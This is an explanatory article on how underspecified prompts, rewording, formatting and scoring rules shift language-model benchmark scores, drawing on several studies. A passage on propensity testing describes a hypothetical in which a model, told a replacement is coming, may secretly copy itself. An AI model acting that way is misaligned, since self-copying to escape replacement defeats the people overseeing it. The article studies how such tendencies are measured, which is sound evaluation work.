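# How prompt specification changes language-model test results

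## What a test prompt specifies and what it leaves open

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with known answers, to measure what these programs can do. The text a model receives for an item is called the prompt. Prompt specification is everything in that prompt: standing instructions, the situation, the question, the required answer format and any worked examples.

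A score depends on both the model and what the test's author wrote down or left out. When a model fails an item and then passes a revised version, the failure may have come from the model, the question or the marking. Whether the score reflects the model's abilities depends on which of these caused the failure.

### The parts of a prompt

In an invented test item, Ravi is walking home on a hot afternoon with two errands left. He needs to buy a tub of ice cream for his freezer at the supermarket, which takes five minutes, and collect a parcel from the post office next door, where the queue takes forty. Which errand should he do first? The intended answer is the post office, because the ice cream would melt in the queue.

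| Part | In the errands item |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing text before every item) | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Instructions | "Read the situation and choose the better order." |
| Scenario | Ravi, the heat, the two errands and how long each takes |
| Answer format | "Reply with 'supermarket' or 'post office' only." |
| Examples | A solved item about someone who must charge a phone before a long call |

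The model never receives the gold answer (the answer the test's makers count as correct) or the scoring rule (the procedure that marks the model's output right or wrong), but both determine the score. The harness is the software that presents the test, manages the model's context and tools, and collects the answers.

Real test prompts often specify less than this. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) gave two models a system prompt asking for brief answers in the form of a list, followed by a benchmark question with no scenario, date or examples. Prompts for commercial products are longer but still leave things out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine the prompt of a travel adviser. The prompt sets a task (personal recommendations), a tone (friendly and casual) and some behaviours (make no bookings, clarify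 ambiguous preferences), but leaves open whether the adviser should warn about bad weather or mention visas.

### Rewording, ambiguity and underspecification

A rewording, such as "Which of the two errands ought Ravi to run first?", changes a prompt's words but keeps its meaning. The task and its correct answer stay the same, so any resulting change in score is called prompt sensitivity.

An ambiguous item has two or more definite readings that lead to different correct answers. An example is "Ravi wants an ice cream and has a parcel to collect. Which first?" He should collect the parcel first if he wants a tub for the freezer, but buy the ice cream first if he wants a cone to eat in the queue.

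An underspecified item lacks the information needed to answer it, as in "Ravi has one errand at the supermarket and one at the post office. Which first?"

Researchers often use "underspecified" for the last two together. Yang and colleagues define it as the omission of essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Huang and colleagues sort underspecified questions into four types, with examples from existing datasets:

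- a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country)
- a name with several bearers (the Giants, who are both a football team and a baseball team)
- an unsettled perspective (whether the First World War "broke out" in the political or the military sense)
- an unsettled standard (the "best" smartwatches)

On the narrower definitions, the questions about the Giants and the war are ambiguous, while those about the capital and the smartwatches are underspecified. The distinction affects how an evaluator can fix a question. The evaluator can leave the Giants question as worded and accept the right answer for either team, but can't mark "what's the capital?" fairly without naming the country, unless the test gives credit for asking which country is meant.

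### Why prompts have gaps

People leave most things out when they speak, and the standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that speakers expect each other to cooperate, and he grouped these expectations under four headings: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), Quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear). In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person says he is low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner, without adding that it is open. Grice was unsure whether saying too much breaks a rule or only wastes time, but he noted that surplus detail can mislead because hearers look for a point in it. Similarly, a sentence added to a test prompt supplies a fact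 and also hints that the fact matters.

How much a speaker can leave out depends on common ground, a term that Stalnaker (2002) traces to Grice's lectures. The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. It can be personal, from joint experience, or communal, from belonging to the same group, such as dentists. When people are unsure what they share, they check. In an exchange Clark reports, a man asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, and she asks "Have a car?" before answering. A model answering a single-turn test item cannot check in this way, and the item's author, like the newspaper reporter Clark describes, has to guess what an absent audience already knows. Clark also says that English-speaking chatbots share only one community with their users, that of English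 speakers. That seems too strong for models whose training text includes the writing of dentists and physicists, but a model certainly has no shared past with the author of a test.

Deciding which unstated facts matter is also hard. AI researchers met this difficulty long before language models, as the frame problem. The narrow form of the problem is how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs almost M × N extra formulas, such as one stating that painting an object does not move it. Logicians have more or less solved that version. Philosophers took from it the wider question of how to tell which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The teapot stays where it is, but a spoon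 in the cup moves too. The bare patch of shelf is irrelevant if the robot is making tea but important if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that anything could be relevant. If he is right, no author can list every fact that a test item relies on, such as the fact that Ravi's freezer works. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) also links the frame problem to the car wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash without mentioning that the car has to be there.

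### Intended inferences and omissions

Every item has gaps, so it is useful to ask who could fill them. The scenario does not mention that ice cream melts, but the correct answer depends on it. This fact is an unstated constraint, and any competent adult would supply it. Supplying it is an intended inference, a step the model is meant to make on its own because the test measures the ability to make it.

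Now suppose the gold answer were "supermarket" because the test's author had pictured a supermarket that shuts in ten minutes but forgot to write that down. No reader could infer the closing time from the prompt, so the gap is an omission by the author.

Stating the missing fact in the prompt as an explicit constraint closes either gap. Adding "The ice cream will melt within twenty minutes" makes the item easier and may remove what it was meant to measure, while adding "The supermarket shuts in ten minutes" repairs the item. Each revision adds one sentence and will probably raise scores, so an evaluator has to judge the original gap to decide whether the higher score is fairer.

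The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrates this judgement with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals* (web version of 1996). Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a dunce who proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle does not rule one out. If bridges are excluded, he proposes a helicopter, and if he is told the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. McCarthy holds that it would be "cheating" to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. Humans do not need these additions, and the only wording without loopholes might be an English version of the formal representation that the solver is meant to reach by common sense.

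Puzzles come with a convention that nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or common sense implies. Someone crossing a real river would treat that as a guess to check. So "it depends whether Ravi has a cool bag" is a poor answer to a puzzle but decent advice, and a prompt that doesn't indicate whether it is a puzzle or a request for advice leaves out something that matters.

It is not always clear whether a reader can infer what a prompt leaves unstated. One practical check is to give the item, exactly as written, to competent people who have not seen the gold answer. If they converge on that answer, a reader can fill in the missing information. If their answers vary widely, the author probably left something out. The people tested must be competent in the relevant community, because accountants, for example, may all supply a filing deadline that nobody else knows.

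### What a wrong first answer can mean

Suppose a model answers "supermarket" and the scoring rule marks it wrong. There are at least five possible explanations, and they imply different results for a revised prompt.

| Explanation | In the errands item | What should happen on revision |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model cannot get from heat and a long queue to melted ice cream | Rewording does not help. Stating that the ice cream will melt may help here, but the model fails the next item with a similar unstated constraint |
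| Another reasonable reading | The prompt had only "an ice cream", and the model took it for a cone | A phrase that fixes one reading switches the answer, and a phrase that fixes the other switches it back |
| Habitual default | The model picks the quicker job in any question about two errands | The answer stays the same when the deciding fact changes. A request to write out the purpose of each errand first, which adds no facts, may change it |
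| Faulty gold answer | The scenario supports "supermarket" and the answer key is wrong | Clearer wording leaves the "error" in place. Correcting the key removes it |
| Faulty scoring rule | The model recommended the post office but also mentioned the supermarket | Marking the saved answers again changes the score without a new run |

Several of these have occurred in practice. When Huang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the question in their paper's title, it answered Leicester City, while the benchmark's gold answer was Manchester City. The gold answer makes sense if "championship" means the English Premier League, but England's second division is called the Championship, so the model's reading was plausible. According to Jo, most wrong answers to the car wash question come from a tendency to treat it as a question about distance. Jo's first scoring rule also failed. It searched for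 the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every response that discussed both as ambiguous, so the pass rate was 0% in every condition.

The most natural revision is to state the missing fact, but an evaluator learns little from that change alone. The score can rise whether the model had failed to infer the fact, interpreted the item differently or followed a habit. A minimal pair, two versions of an item that differ in only one fact, separates these explanations better. If tinned tomatoes replace the ice cream, a model that was relying on the melting should no longer treat the post office as the only acceptable answer. New items that leave out the same kind of fact also help. More than one explanation can be true at once, for instance when a model follows a habit mainly where the wording is loose.

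Right answers need as much scrutiny as wrong ones, because a model can pass an item that leaves something unspecified if its default happens to match the gold answer. Yang and colleagues found that models met unstated requirements almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases, but that this success was less stable across prompts and model versions than success on stated requirements.

### Capability and propensity

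A wrong answer can also come from a model that could have given the right one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a model's capabilities as the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Test scores record performance, so evaluators must infer competence from them.

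The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. The usual model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chances change around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A propensity can do harm in excess as well as in shortage, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

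P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages.

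Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also measure the tendency to answer without knowing instead of holding back, which matters when a prompt leaves out needed information. A model given the underspecified version of Ravi's errands may be able to detect that nothing settles the order and still tend to pick an answer. If the answer format allows only "supermarket" or "post office", the test can't distinguish this model from one that fails to detect the gap.

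Prompts meant to measure propensities have a specification problem of their own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a short hypothetical in which a model learns that a replacement will arrive tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and must say whether it will. In the real situation, an AI agent (a model with tools that can act for itself) would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and one cheerful email about a new model, and would have to work out the rest. The short prompt leaves out nearly all of these surroundings and states the decisive facts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case against generalising from such answers preliminary, and whether the answers match what agents do is an open empirical question. But a prompt that supplies the inference can inflate the score in a capability test, and in a propensity test it replaces the situation in which the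 model would have to show the tendency.

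## How scores move when only the wording or layout changes

Adding a missing fact to a prompt also changes the prompt's wording, length and often its layout. Any of these changes can move the score, even if the fact makes no difference. Before crediting a higher score to the fact, an evaluator needs to know how much the score moves when the wording, length or layout changes but the task stays the same.

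### Spread

To find out, researchers write several equivalent templates, which are fixed texts with slots where the harness inserts each item. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define the performance spread as the gap between the best and worst scores. If m(p) is a model's accuracy with template p, then

spread = max m(p) − min m(p)

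Suppose two invented models answer the same 100 questions under three templates.

| Template | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Question: … Answer: …" | 72 | 70 | A by 2 |
| "QUESTION … ANSWER …" | 61 | 69 | B by 8 |
| "Please answer this question: …" | 77 | 71 | A by 6 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| Spread | 16 | 2 | |

An evaluator who tests only with the capitalised template will conclude that B is the better model, while one who uses only the polite template will conclude that A is. Suppose an evaluator then adds a missing fact to the capitalised template and A's score rises from 61 to 70. That nine-point gain is well below the 16 points that A's score moves without any new fact. The same gain for B would be much stronger evidence that the fact helped, because B's scores have a spread of only 2 points.

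Spread depends only on the two most extreme templates, so testing more templates can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points of spread in about 17% of their tasks. Some researchers therefore report the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. Scores also vary by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will score between about 61 and 79 on most random draws of 100 questions, so templates tested on different small samples will give different scores even if the wording has no effect.

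### Formatting and paraphrase in earlier models

To study layout alone, Sclar and colleagues wrote rules that generate prompt formats, in which each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The rules change capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, but not the words. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and tested several sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Every prompt included the task's instruction and one or five solved examples, which stayed the same across formats.

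The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but on several tasks it exceeded 70. In one task, the model classifies a passage by the kind of stereotype it involves (gender, profession, race or religion). Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Blind guessing among four labels would give about 25%, so the colons probably made the model favor particular wrong labels.

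The spread in scores persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). Rankings also changed with the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the order by at least as much. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so evaluators could not fix the problem by using one good format for every model.

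Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each task's instruction, then checked the paraphrases by hand and discarded the faulty ones (10% for one benchmark and about 16% for another). This left roughly 240 paraphrases per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. They tested 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ran a smaller check on OpenAI models.

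Small edits had large and inconsistent effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Mizrahi and colleagues measured how similar the model rankings were across paraphrases using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

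They proposed testing with many prompts and choosing a summary score that fits the purpose. A developer who will tune a prompt for one product can compare models by their best prompts, while someone who wants a model that handles any user's phrasing should look at the average. Models built on LLaMA roughly matched those built on Google's T5 on best-prompt scores but lagged on average scores. Some benchmark makers have since adopted the practice. *FIN-bench-v2* (Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues, 2025), for example, supplies five hand-written wordings for every task in a Finnish test suite.

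### Right answers marked wrong

These early results depended on fixed scoring rules. Mizrahi and colleagues counted a BIG-bench answer as correct only if it matched the gold answer character for character, which they called somewhat strict. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the model's most probable valid option as its answer. When they instead checked whether the output began with the gold answer, accuracy varied more between formats. A single small formatting change moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time under this matching rule, compared with 11% under the probability rule. The prompts were the same, so the scoring rule affected how sensitive the models appeared.

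Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rules produce much of the reported sensitivity. One of their examples comes from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories. Its usual scoring rule, F1, counts shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the gold answer) with recall (the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced):

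F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the gold answer is "50 years" and the model writes "50 years", it scores 1. If it writes "Fifty years", only "years" matches, so precision and recall are both one half and the score is 0.5. "It lasted fifty years" scores 0.33. A template that encourages full sentences will therefore lower a model's score even when it gives the same answer in substance.

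Probability rules can fail in a similar way. In one template, Hua and colleagues told the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that complies begins with "I", so the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first word are a poor guide to which option it would choose.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the answers both with the usual fixed rules and with a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply and asked whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge model, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent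 across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

A judge model could have faults of its own, so three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge on five of the six benchmarks and less well on NarrativeQA. A carefully written fixed rule that recognised equivalent expressions also worked for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, where scores were about as steady as with the judge.

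This is good evidence that crude marking can make models look more sensitive to prompt changes than they are. It doesn't refute the earlier findings, because Hua and colleagues ran their own prompts and did not re-mark the old answers. Newer models can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because the standard deviation for an older one, a LLaMA-2 chat model, fell from 14 points to 2. But some variation remained even with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking correlation for the four open models reached only 0.50.

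### Minimal prompts and prompts with instructions

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute part of the sensitivity to the prompts that researchers use. Many studies of sensitivity borrowed a style from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, in which the prompt is text for the model to continue. To classify a film review, for instance, the researcher supplies the review followed by "All in all, the film was". The prompt doesn't state that the task is classification or that the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative".

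Pecher and colleagues call such prompts underspecified or minimal. For each task, they compared ten of these prompts with ten instruction prompts, such as "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." The tasks were classifying film reviews (SST2), sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and answering four-option exam questions (MMLU). The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, each with and without instruction tuning. The instruction prompts give more information, so the two styles differ in more than wording. Within each set of ten, only the wording varies, so the researchers could compare how sensitive a model is to wording under each style.

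They read off answers in two ways:

- **From probabilities.** The software looks at the model's probabilities for the next word and picks the permitted label with the highest one, however small.
- **From generated text.** The model writes up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software searches them for the labels. If it finds exactly one, that is the answer. If it finds none or several, the answer counts as wrong.

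With generated text, minimal prompts often did no better than random guessing, because the models carried on describing the film instead of naming a label. Instruction prompts did much better. With probabilities, the results depended on the model and the task. For LLaMA-3.1 without instruction tuning, they were:

| Task | Minimal prompts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Instruction prompts: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
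|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Exam questions | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |

Sensitivity fell by about two fifths on the reviews and almost vanished on the exam questions, but it rose elsewhere. With the instruction prompts, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2 were less accurate and more variable on film reviews, and Pecher and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the news stories. Including two solved examples per label was the most consistent remedy, especially with instruction-tuned models.

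The probabilities help to explain why minimal prompts are fragile. For LLaMA-3.1 on the news stories, the four topic labels together had an average probability of about 0.06% after a minimal prompt, so the software was choosing among words that the model would almost never have written. A slight change in wording can more easily change the order of such small probabilities, but they can still carry information. In one group of minimal prompts for film reviews, the labels averaged about 0.05% probability and LLaMA-3.2 still chose correctly 76% of the time. Pecher and colleagues therefore go too far in describing such choices as more or less random.

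Pecher and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the right label from the activity in each layer of the models. For most combinations of model and task, the probe did well on the middle layers whichever style of prompt they used, but got worse near the output. That suggests the middle layers contained much of the information needed for the right answer, but the output didn't reflect it. But the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up information that the model itself doesn't use.

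The new results imply that the sensitivity earlier studies measured with minimal prompts partly reflects how little information those prompts gave the model. Sparse prompts don't explain all the earlier findings, though. Pecher and colleagues include Sclar and colleagues among the researchers whose prompts had no task description, but Sclar and colleagues put an instruction and at least one solved example in every prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues also used full instructions. Scoring rules and weaker models more likely explain what those two teams saw. The new results also cover only three small LLaMA models and use text matching that can miss a correct reply.

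### Recent reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them with three different prompts on the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The minimal prompt introduced the question in one sentence and asked for the answer. The structured prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a method for eliminating wrong options. The constrained prompt told the model to give only the letter of the answer.

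Ku used 1,037 questions from ten older tests and 77 from the April 2025 exam, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. On the older questions, Cochran's Q test showed no significant overall difference between the prompts for any model. A sample that is too small can hide a real difference, so Ku also ran an equivalence test on nine comparisons per model. This test assumes that two prompts' scores differ by at least two percentage points, and treats them as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

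| Model | Minimal | Structured | Constrained | Comparisons shown to be within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 of 9 |
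| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 of 9 |

The spreads are far smaller than those Sclar and colleagues reported, but the top models had almost no room to improve, and very easy items can hide sensitivity. The item response formula from the previous section, P = σ(a(θ − b)), shows why. Suppose a is 1 and clumsy wording adds 0.5 to an item's difficulty. If a model's ability is 4 units above the original difficulty, its chance of answering correctly falls by about 1 point, from 98.2% to 97.1%. If its ability is only 0.3 units above, the chance falls by about 12 points, from 57.4% to 45.0%.

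The two small models are a useful check because they scored in a range where an effect of the prompt should be visible. Their accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points between prompts on the larger question set, although their answers varied too much for the equivalence test to confirm that the prompts were interchangeable. On the 77-question exam, the 8B model had scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the constrained one, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when Ku used more questions.

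Three prompts are far fewer than the dozens or hundreds in earlier work, and a wider search could find a bad one. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Panossian (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and the older GPT-4.1 in a randomised trial, reported in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*. The models turned written psychological theories into small programs. Half the prompts presented a theory's statements as connected prose, and half presented the same statements under labels such as "HOLD FIXED" and "INTERVENE". The labelled layout did not reliably make the two models' programs more alike. Similarity is a different outcome from accuracy, and the layout could have changed both models' programs without making them more alike. Panossian also cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that word choice alone measurably shifts the quality of a model's output.

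### Steady averages and changing answers

A stable average can hide many changes in individual answers. In the hand-marked sample that Hua and colleagues collected, 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict. For GPQA Diamond the figure was 48%. The models always chose their most probable next word, so most of these changes probably came from the templates rather than random sampling. The changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

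Ku found something similar after shuffling the order of the answer options. The 7B model got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 right only in the shuffled order, so nearly 30% of its results changed while its accuracy moved by less than one point. Five of GPT-5's 1,037 results changed. Some of the 7B model's changes were not caused by the shuffling, since the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions when Ku repeated an identical prompt.

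Score changes from rewording matter most in tests with only one or a few questions, where they can't average out over many questions. Suppose a model recommends the post office in 5 of 10 runs of Ravi's errands, and in 7 of 10 once the prompt states that the ice cream will melt. If five plain rewordings of the original prompt give counts anywhere from 4 to 7, there is no clear evidence that the added fact helped. If the rewordings stay between 4 and 6 and adding the fact raises the count to 10, it probably did help. The comparison prompts should reword existing sentences. Adding a sentence about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the supermarket's sign, would be a poor control because any added sentence acts as a hint.

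## The same request given in full and with requirements missing

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same facts in three forms: the original instruction, a list of reworded pieces, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. They did this to separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of new wording.

Incomplete requests are common in practice. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2025) in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

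### Cutting an instruction into pieces

One of the original instructions is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need to have 60? The cut version has five pieces:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

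The answer is five hours, because eight of the 20 snowballs made each hour melt. A model that has seen only the first four pieces could reasonably answer three hours.

To make the pieces, GPT-4o split each instruction into segments that carry one fact each, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three segments. GPT-4o then rewrote the segments as conversational remarks that make sense on their own, with the overall goal first. The researchers ran three versions ten times each: the original, the pieces as a list, and the list in shuffled order. They discarded the instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original's score. Two researchers reviewed the remaining instructions by hand.

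In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had every piece of the instruction and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fit the conversation, so a model that asked a relevant question would usually get the answer. The tested model was not told that more information was coming. Software scored every full answer the model gave, and the highest score counted for the conversation. The model therefore had several attempts in a conversation, but only one when it received the whole instruction at once.

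### The drop in scores

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each instruction in each form. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average on the original instructions, scored as follows out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
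| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call software tools, such as a music player | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores averaged 39% lower in conversation than with the original instruction. When the models received all the pieces at once, they kept about 95% of their original scores.

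The list is the control for rewording because it contains the same reworded pieces as the conversation. If the new wording had confused the models or lost a fact, scores on the list would have fallen too. They hardly fell, except in three weaker models, which kept 86% to 92% of their scores. The 80% rule makes the list results look better, because the researchers had already discarded instructions that did badly as lists. But the same rule applied to the instructions in the conversations, so rewording can't explain most of the 39% drop.

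The list doesn't show whether the drop comes from information missing from the early turns or from spreading the task over several messages, since a model may have seen every fact by the last turn. Laban and colleagues ran a translation task in which each turn added two German sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Splitting a task over several turns therefore doesn't always lower scores, at least when the model can complete each part without the later ones.

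They also tried adding a final message that told the model its earlier answers were wrong and listed every piece of the request again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in the ordinary conversations and 76.6 with this extra message. It averaged 90.9 when the conversation began with the full list, about 14 points higher than when the list came after its earlier attempts.

Much of the drop came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten scores for each instruction:

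aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. A model that solves a problem in its better runs has the ability to solve it, so lack of ability explains little of the overall drop. This scoring favours conversations, because a model with several attempts is more likely to get at least one good score.

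In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting each instruction into just two pieces widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. Setting the randomness in word choice to its lowest level for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can alter everything that follows.

### From an early assumption to a wrong answer

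A conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the test, shows how this can happen. The simulated user first asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without describing them. The model assumed four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant at 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille at 320, and calculated figures for them instead of asking what Andrew had made.

The user then said that Andrew had made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model kept its invented pastries and added the rolls as a fifth kind, at a guessed 85 calories each. When the user mentioned 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model added a sixth kind, at a guessed 120 calories each. The user next said that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model used this to revise the calorie counts for the croissant and the mille-feuille, neither of which Andrew had made.

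The last two messages supplied the missing figures. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories, so the model correctly calculated 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls. A normal blueberry muffin has 450, so it correctly calculated 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins. It then stopped, and the software recorded 45,000 as its answer instead of the correct total of 85,000.

The model had done all the necessary arithmetic except the final addition. By then, the request for a total was five messages back, and the model seems to have treated the last message as a question about muffins alone. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the general drop to a similar cause, a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them. They report that a method designed to close this gap recovers a significant part of the loss.

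In general, conversations with early answers had lower scores. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered on the first turn, so Laban and colleagues couldn't make the comparison. The models chose when to answer, so some of the difference may come from the problems themselves. For example, problems whose opening piece invites a guess might be harder. But the length of the answers also suggests that early assumptions persisted. Correct Python programs reached in conversation were on average 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction.

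Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. They believe it underestimates the problem, since real users also misunderstand terms, give up or never supply a needed fact. That isn't certain, because the simulated user was told to be lazy and give minimal information, and it rarely corrected a wrong assumption. A real person who had baked cinnamon rolls would probably object to a reply about raspberry mille-feuille. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current ones.

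### Requirements that models meet without being told

A missing fact in an arithmetic problem changes the correct answer. In prompts for commercial products, the missing information is more often a preference about the output, such as whether a travel adviser should warn about bad weather. Yang and colleagues measured how often models satisfy such preferences when the prompt doesn't state them.

The study used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. For each task, the researchers gathered possible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and mistakes in models' outputs, then kept 20 that human annotators considered important. Each main test prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a judge model checked whether the outputs met each requirement. The judge model agreed with human checkers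 95.6% of the time.

The 41.1% figure from the first section is the share of cases in which a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs, so a model that warned about the weather in 90% of relevant replies would not count. The share was higher for requirements about format (70.7%) and much lower for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as weather warnings (22.9%). Overall, models were 22.6% less likely to meet a requirement when the prompt didn't state it.

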